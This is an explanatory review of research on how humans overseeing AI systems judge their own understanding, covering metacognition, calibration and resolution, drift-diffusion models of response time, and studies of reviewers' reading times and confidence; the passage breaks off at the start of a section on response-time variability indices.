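# What response times, eye-tracking and think-aloud reports show about how well people overseeing AI monitor their own understanding

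## Overseers' judgements of their own understanding, and what would count as a test of them

Human oversight of an AI system means checking its output and then accepting, correcting or rejecting it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using the system for a particular task. In their account, the ability to step in depends partly on understanding, since an overseer who does not understand an output cannot recognise when to act on it. Overseers therefore have to judge their own understanding as well as the AI's work. Psychologists study such judgements as part of metacognition, which covers how people monitor their own thinking and use that monitoring to guide what they do. Researchers can ask overseers about their understanding, or they can observe the monitoring as it happens through how long people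 take, where they look and what they say.

In a case close to one that Gaube and colleagues describe, a radiologist receives a scan of a patient's head. An AI tool has highlighted a region, given a probability of bleeding and drafted a report, which she must sign or change. She has to decide whether the draft is right. She also has to decide whether she understands the scan and the draft well enough to act on her view, and nobody tells her whether she does. She signs if she feels sure; otherwise she goes back to the images, opens last year's scan or rings a colleague. Mistaken confidence is harmful because it leads her to skip the checks that would have revealed the error.

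### Monitoring, control and the cues behind them

The standard account of this self-regulation comes from research on memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into two levels. At the object level a person does the work itself: the radiologist sees a bright patch, recalls what a bleed looks like and compares the two. At the meta-level she keeps a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops a piece of thinking. Control itself brings back no information, so a person can control their thinking only as well as they monitor it.

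Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the scheme from memorising to reasoning and problem solving. They compare the process to a thermostat, which registers the temperature in the background and switches the furnace on or off. People first form an impression of whether they can solve a problem at all. Their first answer comes with a "feeling of rightness", and their confidence then shifts as they work until it reaches a final level. People spend less time rethinking their first answer, and change it less often, when the feeling of rightness is strong. Handing the task to another person or an AI is also a control decision, like deciding whether to rethink an answer.

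People cannot directly check whether they have understood something. A radiologist could check her interpretation of a scan this way only if she already knew the correct one, and then she would not need to check. Instead, she has to rely on by-products of her own thinking, such as how quickly an answer came, how familiar the material seems and whether anything clashed. Psychologists call these heuristic cues. Ackerman's *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* describes people as continually assessing their chance of success and using the result to decide where to put effort. The cues are often good guides, because people tend to get easy problems right, but they are not guaranteed to be accurate.

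The best-documented cue is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind or a text can be read. In one experiment that Ackerman and Thompson review, people saw an anagram, an equation or a word puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions that appeared after 50 milliseconds more often than solutions that appeared after 150 or 300, whether or not the solutions were right. This is a simple reviewing task, and the delay affected people's judgements even though it was too short to carry any information about correctness. Familiarity can mislead in a similar way, because people are more confident when they reason about familiar content, even where the familiarity makes them reason worse. *Metareasoning* (Ball and Richardson, 2025), a survey of work since the 2017 framework, describes experiments in which people could tell their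 right answers from their wrong ones, but imperfectly. People who gave the tempting wrong answer to a trick question were about as confident as people who had correctly answered general-knowledge questions.

An AI's output is usually well written whether or not it is correct, so fluency ought to be a worse cue for judging it than for judging one's own thoughts. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers reduce the experience of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor themselves, and so encourage them to accept answers rather than check them. This is plausible, but most of the laboratory evidence on fluency concerns people solving problems themselves, so applying it to professionals reviewing documents is an inference.

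Misplaced confidence matters partly because people act on it. Ackerman and Thompson describe studies in which people decided whether to act on each of their answers, for example by giving a treatment for a fictitious disease. Confident people acted in line with their decision whether or not it was accurate. Overconfident people acted when they should have held back, and underconfident people held back even when they were right. An overseer who made the same errors would approve faulty outputs and needlessly rework sound ones.

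### Outcomes, self-ratings and process measures

Evidence about an overseer's understanding comes in three kinds. Outcomes record whether the overseer's verdict was right. Self-ratings record how sure the overseer says they are, or how well they say they understood. Process measures record how the overseer reached the verdict: how long they took, where they looked and what they said as they worked.

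Outcomes look like the obvious choice, but they often arrive late or never, and a right verdict need not reflect any understanding. If an AI is correct on 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who approves everything unread is also correct on 95. Self-ratings are cheap, but they inherit every weakness of the cues behind them. Nelson and Narens recommend treating people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, much as a specialist in optics studies the distortions of a telescope instead of trusting the view through it. They report an experiment in which students studied each item until they were sure of recalling it with complete certainty. On the later test the students recalled 49%. (Some of the shortfall is presumably forgetting between study and test, which the students had failed to foresee.)

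Process measures have the attraction of catching monitoring in the act, case by case, before anyone knows the outcome. They require a longer inference, however. Suppose the radiologist's workstation logs 40 seconds on the scan. To conclude that she understood it, one has to pass through three steps:

1. From behaviour to attention or effort. She may have spent 25 of the 40 seconds answering a colleague's question, with the image open and her eyes resting on it.
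2. From attention or effort to monitoring. She may have looked hard because hospital procedure prescribes a fixed sequence of views, without asking herself at any point whether the draft made sense to her. People also go on collecting information after it has stopped being useful, as Ackerman and Thompson note, even when they have to pay for it.
3. From monitoring to comprehension. She may have asked herself whether she understood, felt that she did, and been wrong.

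The steps also fail in the other direction. An expert who recognises a bleed in four seconds shows almost no sign of effort, but her understanding may be excellent.

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, analysed six months of logs from an accounting system in which an AI categorises transactions and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects each one. The logs held 541,621 decisions by 483 reviewers, who left the AI's answer unchanged 71% of the time. Sinha and Pandey built a behavioural profile that gave high marks for fast, consistent reviewing with few self-revisions. They then compared it with how often corrections survived, meaning that no other reviewer later overturned them, for each pairing of a reviewer and a client business. Among the pairings with few self-revisions, 1,211 had corrections that survived 99.2% of the time and scored 70.1 on the profile. Another 577 scored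 higher, at 76.2, although their corrections survived only 5.2% of the time.

The contrast between 99.2% and 5.2% is partly built in, because Sinha and Pandey split the groups by survival. The more important finding is that the profile failed to separate the groups, and the difference it did show ran opposite to the expected direction. Survival also covers only corrections, so it would not reveal a reviewer who repeatedly confirmed the AI's mistakes. Sinha and Pandey both work for the company that sells the system, though their result gives little support to scoring staff by their logs.

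An overseer's activity can mislead, just as speed does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people overseeing a coding agent, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

### What could count as a test of understanding

If behaviour and self-ratings are both indirect, researchers need some criterion of comprehension to hold them against. None of the available ones is clean.

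The most common test is to plant errors in the AI's output and count how many the overseer catches. This test is closest to the purpose of oversight; Gaube and colleagues name error detection as one of three ways in which oversight can be effective, alongside taking over when the AI fails and achieving more together than either could alone. The researcher knows the correct answer for every case, so they can score each verdict and compare it with the time, gaze or confidence recorded for that case. But an overseer can spot a superficial error, such as an impossible date, without understanding anything else on the page, or miss a wrong digit despite following the argument. Someone who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the test also has to include sound outputs and count false alarms. Planted errors may also differ from the ones the AI makes by itself. A typical session has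 room for only a handful of planted errors, so each person's score is very coarse.

Another approach is to show people new cases and ask them to predict what the AI will do. Success suggests that they have a working model of the system, including some sense of where it goes wrong. Overseers need such a model to decide which outputs to check more closely. Success is weaker evidence that they understand the output at hand. A person can learn from experience that a tool over-reports bleeding in older patients, and predict its outputs well, without knowing why it does this or whether it is doing so now. Conversely, a radiologist can understand one scan completely and be unable to predict the tool's reading of the next.

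Teachers and thesis examiners test understanding by asking people to explain the work in their own words. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose the same test for companies whose AI systems now write most of their code. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without help from an AI. They would need a deep understanding of the design and of how the implementation behaves, good familiarity with the key findings, and only a limited understanding of the internal causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody in the field fully has. An explanation can expose a gap in understanding that a yes-or-no verdict would hide. However, it also favours eloquent people and can penalise experts whose skill is largely perceptual and hard to put into words. It shows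 what someone understands on the day of the audit, perhaps after preparing the evening before, rather than what they understood when they approved the work. The scheme is still a proposal, and there are no results yet on whether people who pass catch more errors.

The most demanding criterion is transfer, in which people apply what they have understood to a new problem without the AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments of roughly this kind by Shen and Tamkin, who had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI did worse on conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and were not significantly faster on average. Transfer is hard to fake, but it can be too strict a criterion, because an overseer may understand a document well enough to approve it and still be unable to write the next one. People who were more skilled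 from the start will also do better on the new problem, regardless of what they learned from the old one.

The right criterion depends on what the overseer's approval is supposed to guarantee. If it is supposed to guarantee that this output contains no serious error, the criterion should be whether the overseer can detect such errors, and the other criteria help explain why detection failed. If the overseer also has to maintain the work or answer for it later, detecting errors is not enough.

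### Calibration and resolution

Given a criterion, we can assess how well a person's confidence matches it in two ways, which people often lump together as "good self-knowledge". Calibration is how closely the person's average confidence matches their average accuracy. Resolution is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

Suppose two reviewers judge the same ten AI outputs, and both get the same seven right and the same three wrong. After each verdict, each reviewer estimates how likely they are to be right.

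| Case | Verdict | Reviewer A's confidence | Reviewer B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | wrong | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | wrong | 90% | 40% |
| 6 | right | 80% | 90% |
| 7 | right | 50% | 90% |
| 8 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 40% |
| 10 | right | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 70% right | 70% | 75% |

Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated on average, with 70% confidence and 70% of verdicts right. But A's confidence averages 70% on both the right and the wrong verdicts, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Reviewer B is five points overconfident but has perfect resolution. If each has time to recheck three cases, starting with those they feel least sure of, A rechecks cases 2, 4 and 7 and finds one mistake, about what a random draw would yield, while B finds all three mistakes.

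A common score for resolution is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Reviewer A scores 0.5, the level of chance, and Reviewer B scores 1. Resolution is more useful to an overseer deciding what to recheck, while calibration matters more to someone deciding how far to rely on the overseer's judgement overall. Papers use these terms differently. Sinha and Pandey use "calibration" to mean correcting the AI when and only when it is wrong, which describes the accuracy of a reviewer's verdicts more than the match between confidence and accuracy.

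People can also become better calibrated for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge, such as copying a well-calibrated adviser's confidence. In the first of two studies in *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 128 people predicted strangers' incomes without AI, and 90.6% were overconfident. In the second, with 159 people, those who answered first and then saw an AI's suggestion had better-calibrated confidence than those with no AI. Cau and Spano attribute the gain to people following the AI's predictions and confidence scores without assessing its advice critically.

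People's monitoring of their own understanding can improve without their understanding the AI any better. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments, with 149 German estate agents and 200 finance and insurance professionals, who could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first saw an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better judges of their own ability and delegated more effectively, although their understanding of the AI did not change. The improvement occurred mainly where the AI's logic differed from their own, which lowered their confidence.

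### Comparing cases and comparing people

Researchers can relate any of these measures to understanding by comparing different people or by comparing the same person across cases, and the two relationships may have opposite signs. For example, a novice might catch 30% of errors when she spends 60 seconds on a case and 50% when she spends 120, while an expert might catch 70% in 20 seconds and 90% in 40. The novice is slower than the expert and catches fewer errors, but both catch more when they take longer.

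The between-person comparison suits questions about selection and training, such as whom to put on the night shift. Questions about monitoring are better suited to the within-person comparison, because monitoring means treating one case differently from another. This comparison removes stable differences in skill, reading speed and temperament, but not differences between the cases. Hard cases take longer and also go wrong more often, so a person can slow down in the right places and still make more errors there. Results from one kind of comparison do not support conclusions of the other kind. For example, the bookkeeping profile ranked reviewers against one another, so it does not show whether an individual bookkeeper slowed down on the transactions that needed more time.

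According to Ackerman and Thompson, people who are overconfident on one reasoning task tend to be overconfident on others, but their resolution, or how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, is less consistent across measures. How well a reviewer senses their own errors on contracts may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they do so on code.

### How far self-ratings go wrong when people work with AI

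The most direct evidence on self-ratings comes from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*). In the first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT-4o open beside the question. They had to prompt it at least once per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

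Participants using ChatGPT averaged 12.98 correct answers out of 20, about three and a half more than the 9.45 averaged by an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65. Before starting, participants predicted an average score of 15.96. Afterwards, they believed they had scored 16.50, an overestimate of about three and a half points, which Fernandes and colleagues round to four. Their average estimate was therefore about half a point less accurate after they had worked through all the problems. This suggests that their final estimates depended more on what they already believed about themselves and the AI than on any tracking of their performance during the session.

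Resolution was poor but above chance on average. Confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, and the mean AUC was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. 145 participants reported relying heavily on the AI, typically pasting in the question and taking the answer, which left them little to monitor. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the research from Aalto University, the lead authors' institution, adds that most users rarely prompted more than once per question. In it, Daniela da Silva Fernandes suggests that AI tools could ask users to explain their reasoning further, which would make them confront what they had only assumed they understood.

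It would be easy to conclude that using AI inflates self-assessment, as the university's title has it. The second study does not support that. Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people a bonus for accurate estimates and this time ran their own comparison group:

| Group in the second study | People | Average score out of 20 | Average own estimate | Overestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
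| With AI | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 0.62 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 0.61 |

AI raised the scores, but the two groups misjudged their own performance by almost the same amount and were equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

AI did change who misjudged themselves. Without AI, low scorers tend to overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues modelled the proportion of problems a person thinks they solved as Φ((θ + b)/σ), where θ is the person's skill, b is a bias shared by the group, σ is the noise in self-assessment and Φ is the function that turns the result into a proportion between 0 and 1. A positive b raises everyone's estimate, and a σ above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, so that weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones. In the first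 study, σ was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for the participants with it; in the second, the values were 1.53 and 1.13. With AI, the noise that makes weak performers overestimate themselves more had largely gone, but a general bias remained. Fernandes and colleagues allow that AI may simply have made people equally skilled while leaving them equally unaware.

The two studies' result on AI literacy is the most widely repeated and among the weakest. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their logic-test scores more, but the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.20, or about 4% of the variation between people. Self-rated critical appraisal of AI showed a smaller link, significant only in the second study, and self-rated practical skill showed none. People who overrate themselves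 on a logic test may well overrate themselves on a questionnaire too. The group without AI never received the questionnaire, so the link may have nothing to do with using AI. Still, the data give managers no reason to trust the self-ratings of staff who describe themselves as technically knowledgeable about AI.

These participants were lay people paid by the hour, using a 2024 model that got about a third of the problems wrong, and they weren't responsible for anyone else's scan or accounts. Professionals checking work in their own field may judge themselves better. But the second study paid people to judge themselves accurately, on problems with definite answers, and their judgements were still off by nearly a fifth of the scale.

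## What the time taken on a case says about confidence and effort

Response time is the easiest process measure to collect, because review software usually records when a case opens and when the reviewer submits a verdict. It also gives some indication of confidence, since people tend to be surer of the answers they give quickly. But an answer can be quick or slow for several reasons, and response time alone rarely shows which one applies.

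### Haste and mastery can take the same time

Evidence-accumulation models describe a decision as a running tally. As the radiologist studies a scan, each glance adds a little evidence for signing the draft report or for changing it. Some glances mislead, so the tally wanders, and she decides when it reaches a bound on one side or the other. In the simplest version, the drift-diffusion model, the tally starts at zero, with the right verdict at +a and the wrong one at −a. Three quantities determine the outcome:

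- a, the bound, is how much evidence she wants before she commits herself. Caution raises it and haste lowers it.
- v, the drift, is the average rate at which evidence builds towards the right verdict. It is high when the case is clear or the reviewer is skilled.
- s, the noise, is how much the evidence fluctuates from moment to moment.

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, set out formulas that, in these symbols, become:

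accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number inside it grows. With s set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, four combinations of reviewer and case come out like this:

| Reviewer and case | a | v | Right verdicts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reviewer, ordinary case | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
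| Careful reviewer, ordinary case | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Careful reviewer, murky case | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Expert, clear evidence | 1 | 4.33 | over 99.9% | 0.23 |

The careless reviewer and the expert take the same time on average. The careless one is quick because she decides on little evidence, and she gets more than a quarter of her cases wrong. The expert requires twice as much evidence but gathers it over four times as fast, and is almost never wrong. No one could tell them apart from a log of their times, which is one reason to distrust any score that rewards speed alone, as the bookkeeping profile did.

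Longer times can also go with either higher or lower accuracy. A reviewer who becomes more careful takes longer and gets more cases right. If she is only as careful as before but the evidence is less clear, she also takes longer but gets fewer right. When a case offers no usable evidence, v is zero and the mean time is a²/s², so doubling the bound quadruples the time and leaves her accuracy at 50%.

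Accuracy supplies the missing information. If a reviewer is right on a proportion p of similar cases, av/s² equals half the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the mean time then determines a/v. For the careless reviewer, 73% accuracy gives av = 0.5, and a mean time of 0.23 gives a/v = 0.5, so a must be 0.5 and v must be 1. Researchers therefore need cases with known answers, such as seeded errors, to tell whether a short time reflects haste or mastery.

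In the general formulas, the tally can also start off-centre, which naturally represents a reviewer who expects the AI to be right. Suppose the careful reviewer starts halfway towards approval on ordinary cases. On sound drafts, her mean time falls from 0.76 to 0.44 and she is right 97% of the time. On faulty drafts, she takes about as long as before, 0.79, but approves 36% of them instead of 12%. If most drafts are sound, she looks faster and more accurate overall, even though she misses three times as many faults.

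These models are best known for explaining quick choices between two options, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. A reviewer reading a contract, however, gathers evidence in chunks, decides where to look next and may change her standards halfway through. The formulas help show what a response time could mean, but they aren't suited to estimating a real reviewer's bound from a week of logs.

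### Elapsed time as a cue to certainty

Response time and confidence are related because both depend on how clear the evidence is. People may also use the time itself as a cue, and feel less sure of a decision because it is taking a long time.

In *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) had six observers watch moving dots and judge whether the motion was upwards or downwards. Observers answered with a single eye movement to one of two bars, and where their gaze landed along the bar showed how certain they were. At any given strength of motion, observers were less certain when they took longer to decide, whether their answer was right or wrong.

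The link between longer decisions and lower certainty could still be a by-product of difficulty, because two displays of the same nominal strength are never quite equally clear. In a second experiment, with five observers, Kiani and colleagues lengthened the decision without making it easier or harder. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they played the preceding 160 milliseconds of dots in reverse, which roughly cancelled the evidence those dots had given. Decisions took 223 milliseconds longer on average. Accuracy did not measurably change, and the pooled data were sufficient to detect a shift of about 4.5 percentage points. Certainty still fell, by about as much as expected from the extra time.

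Kiani and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulation was imperfect, since reversing the dots doesn't reverse the random brain activity they set off. They also leave open whether the result extends to complex decisions that take longer than a few seconds. If it does, anything that makes a reviewer take longer to decide without giving her more information, such as a confusing layout, would make her less sure of her verdict even though it is no less likely to be right.

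The reason for the extra time should matter too. *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition* (Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson, 2006) distinguishes effort that a person chooses to invest from effort that the material demands. Extra time on a scan should raise a radiologist's confidence if she chose to spend it because the patient is a child, but lower it if she needed it because the image is confusing. The workstation would log the same time in both cases, so the log alone couldn't distinguish them.

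### Settling for less confidence

People are usually less confident in their slow answers than in their quick ones. If they worked on each problem until their confidence reached a fixed target, they would be about equally confident in both. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, proposed that the target falls as people work. Under this "diminishing criterion model", someone will accept after a minute a degree of doubt that would have kept them thinking after ten seconds.

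Ackerman gave 44 students word puzzles in which they had to find one word that goes with three others (*pine*, *crab* and *sauce* all go with *apple*). The students rated their confidence three seconds into each puzzle and every 15 seconds after that. Their confidence rose as they worked, but it still ended lowest on the puzzles that took longest. In one comparison, students kept working when their confidence averaged 33% early on, but submitted an answer at the same average confidence on their slowest puzzles.

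Half of the students were allowed to answer "don't know". Most of them used the option, but they still submitted slow answers they had little confidence in. The same pattern appeared when 40 students answered trick questions that tempt people into a confident wrong answer. *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014), which sets out the theory more fully, reports that the confidence people would settle for fell more steeply over time under low incentives and time pressure. An overseer with a long queue and little to gain from catching one more error works under both conditions.

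Under the model, a long review that ends in approval may mean that the reviewer checked carefully and resolved their doubts, or that they became willing to approve despite them. The time taken and the verdict aren't enough to distinguish the two, but confidence ratings taken partway through a case could be.

Overseers can often pass a difficult case to someone else. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) examined when people choose a similar option, in three experiments with 596 people. In the first, students and members of the public solved verbal analogies, rated their confidence and then chose to submit the answer or opt out. They gained two points for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost points for opting out. The longer people took on answers they submitted, the less confident they tended to be, with average within-person correlations between −0.29 and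 −0.40. For answers they withdrew, confidence averaged between 30% and 39% and showed no reliable relation to time. People seem to lower their standard for submitting as they work, while the level of confidence at which they give up stays roughly the same.

Being able to opt out helped the members of the public, who got 74% to 77% of their submitted answers right, compared with 66% for a group that had to answer everything. But people withdrew only 13% to 15% of their answers. If overseers behave similarly, slow approvals deserve more suspicion than slow referrals, because someone who refers a case has at least acted on their doubt.

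Ackerman's account and the idea that time serves as a cue both predict lower confidence after slow work, and both may be true. Ackerman argues that if people simply based their confidence on their effort, the correlations would be much stronger than they are. That is suggestive, but imprecise confidence ratings would also weaken the correlations. For an employer reading logs, the size of the correlation matters more than its cause. A correlation of −0.35 means that time accounts for about 12% of the variation in a person's confidence from one case to the next. A simple correlation may also miss some of the relation, because Ackerman's model implies a curve instead of a straight line. Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov point this out in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, which extends the model to real web searches.

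### How long people spend on an AI's explanation

An explanation can't help an overseer who doesn't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) first assumed that participants would read explanations, then changed the aim of their study when they saw signs in the logs that this was wrong. They analysed the responses of 283 people recruited online, who each looked at data on 15 university students and predicted who would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or one in the form of highlighted data, a bar chart or written text. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

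Half of the final choices took less than 5.9 seconds, and 44.8% took less than five. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it didn't follow the instruction. This figure may overstate how often people skipped explanations, because the instruction was in the easiest case of the set. Everyone's first choice in that case was right and the AI agreed with it, so people had little reason to read on.

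Fast choices were more accurate than slow ones. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Spillner and colleagues take this as a sign that people who glanced at the explanations were still attempting the task seriously, but it is at least as plausible that they were copying the AI. Copying it on every case would have scored 73%, so the accuracy of the fast choices is no evidence that people evaluated anything. The slow choices were probably less accurate because they included more of the hard cases.

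People took 54% as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Compared with having no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4.0 times as long with text. They also took longer over the AI's suggestion when they had taken longer over their own first choice. Spillner and colleagues put this increase at 26% for each doubling of the time spent on the first choice, but their coefficient implies about 18% if they used natural logarithms for both times. Self-reported experience with AI and knowledge of the subject made no significant difference.

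The effect of agreement does look like monitoring, since people slowed down when they disagreed with the AI. But when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to slow the reviewer down, even though a careful look at the explanation would be most valuable then.

More time did not mean better judgement. People spent longest on the written explanations, which were also the most persuasive, multiplying the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5. Among people without AI experience, those who read them switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and almost as often (73.3%) when they were right and the AI was wrong.

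Some differences in reading time depend more on the reader than on the case. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 810 volunteers from 69 countries judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. Participants could reveal ChatGPT's verdict on each statement and then its explanation. On average, they looked at the verdict for 30% of statements and the explanation for 23%. A questionnaire measured how they usually made decisions, including their vigilance (gathering information thoroughly before deciding) and buckpassing (leaving decisions to others). More vigilant people spent longer on the explanations they opened. People who scored higher on buckpassing spent less time on them, although they asked for the verdict more often.

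Yet accuracy did not differ significantly between decision styles. When the AI was wrong, people who had looked at its verdict were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who had not looked. People presumably looked when they were unsure, so the AI's bad advice can't explain the whole gap. Comparing reviewers' reading times may therefore tell us much more about their temperaments than about who catches errors.

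Speed is still somewhat informative. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which 159 and 316 people solved logic puzzles. Those who followed wrong AI advice more often were also quicker on average. The paper also cites a study of clinical annotation in which people spent extra time on cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them. Those annotators apparently noticed a problem but could not correct it.

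### Higher stakes and slower answers

Organisations often assume that people will check more carefully when more depends on the result. Introzzi tested this in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, by varying how much money participants could win or lose. Participants saw a cloud of dots for half a second, estimated the direction of motion and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, and gave a final answer, which counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction. On high-stakes trials a correct final answer earned 20 euros and an incorrect one cost 10 euros. On low-stakes trials a correct answer earned 1 euro and an incorrect one cost 50 cents. One experiment mixed high-stakes and low-stakes trials, and the other presented them in separate blocks. In both, people worked with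 one adviser matched to their own ability and another that was 20 percentage points more accurate.

People tended to take longer to respond when the stakes were higher, but their final answers were not noticeably better. Having a more competent adviser improved people's use of advice more than raising the stakes did.

In the accumulation model, a person who cares more requires more evidence before deciding, and so should become slower and more accurate. Accuracy improves only while there is evidence left to collect. Introzzi's participants could not look at the dots again, so they could spend the extra time only on weighing two estimates they already had. A radiologist who can reopen the images might gain more from the same motivation. The incentives were also weaker than they sound, because Introzzi averaged the rewards over many trials and capped the total payment at 25 euros. Still, the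 result is a reason not to treat longer reviews of important cases as proof of better reviews.

### Separating thinking time from everything else

Even a perfect theory of decision time would not apply directly to logged times, because they include much more than deciding. Srivastava and colleagues add a separate allowance for the time spent perceiving the material and making the response. This takes a fraction of a second in dot experiments but can take up most of the total in document review.

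The most obvious problem is that longer texts take longer to read. Suppose a reviewer who reads 240 words a minute spends 90 seconds on a 300-word summary and 60 seconds on a 100-word summary. Reading takes 75 seconds of the first review and 25 seconds of the second. That leaves 15 seconds for thought in the first and 35 in the second, more than twice as much. The fourfold effect of text in Spillner and colleagues' study has the same problem, and they suspect that much of the effect comes from reading time.

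Reading speed differs between people, so the calculation needs each reviewer's own speed, ideally measured on similar material that they don't have to judge. The calculation also assumes that reviewers read every word, but a specialist who knows the standard paragraphs will rightly skip them. People speed up during a study as they learn the format. Researchers can show each person the cases in a different random order so that practice doesn't favour particular cases.

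Software delays also inflate recorded times. If the log starts when the reviewer clicks on a case rather than when the images appear, it counts loading time as deliberation. Larger scans load more slowly, so the error varies with the case and doesn't average out. Interruptions are harder to deal with. Ackerman's analogy experiment used unusually long response times and a record of when people switched to another window to identify distracted participants. Neither check would catch a radiologist who answers a colleague's question with the scan still open. Excluding very long times also removes some cases that the reviewer really did agonise over.

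Total time includes both checking and correcting. A reviewer may spot a wrong dose in five seconds and spend two minutes rewriting the paragraph, while a colleague who misses it approves the draft after 30 seconds. Going by total time, the first reviewer seems to have had far more trouble reaching a judgement. Ackerman avoided a similar problem by using multiple-choice answers, so that typing time could not vary with item difficulty. In real work, software can record when the first edit begins, but this separates checking from correcting only roughly, because people often keep checking while they correct.

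The one fairly safe inference after these adjustments is that a reviewer who approves a 2,000-word report in eight seconds has not read it, however skilled she is. She may have had good reason to check only one figure. No length of time supports the conclusion that she read and understood the report. Employers who set time thresholds rely on this asymmetry. How much one person's times vary between easy and hard cases may reveal more than any single time.

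## Response-time variability: adjusting to hard cases or losing attention

Response-time variability is the spread of one person's response times over a series of cases. A reviewer's times may vary because she is monitoring her understanding well and slowing down on hard cases, or because her attention is drifting and her times change for reasons unrelated to the cases. The spread can be equally large in both situations, so it is informative only after the variation related to case difficulty is separated from the rest.

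### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance makes this separation. If T is the time a reviewer takes on a case and D is the case's level of difficulty, then

Var(T) = Var(E[T | D]) + E[Var(T | D)]

Here E[T | D] is her mean time at a given level. The first term on the right is the variance of her mean times across levels, and the second is the average variance of her times within a level. Suppose two reviewers each judge four easy cases and four hard ones:

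| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds on easy cases | 20, 22, 18, 20 | 20, 60, 20, 60 |
| Seconds on hard cases | 60, 62, 58, 60 | 20, 60, 20, 60 |
| Overall mean | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 20.05 | 20 |
| Variance of the mean times across levels | 400 | 0 |
| Average variance within a level | 2 | 400 |
| Share of variance explained by difficulty | 99.5% | 0% |

Reviewers A and B would look alike in a summary of means and standard deviations. Reviewer A averages 20 seconds on easy cases and 60 on hard ones, each 20 seconds from her overall mean, which gives a variance of 20² = 400. Variation among her times on equally hard cases adds only 2. Reviewer B's times vary between 20 and 60 seconds regardless of difficulty.

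The difficulty ratings need a source other than the reviewer's own response times. If a manager labels every slow case as hard, all of B's 60-second cases count as hard, and difficulty then explains 100% of the variance in B's times. Experts can rate the cases beforehand, or researchers can use other people's error rates or design the cases to vary in difficulty.

Even with good ratings, the share can mislead. It doesn't show whether times rose or fell with difficulty, so a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on the hard cases and 60 on the easy ones would also score over 99%. It also tends to be too high in small samples. Over eight cases like these, a reviewer whose times were unrelated to difficulty would still have a share of about 14% on average by chance.

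### The usual indices

Few studies report this split. They more often use one of these measures:

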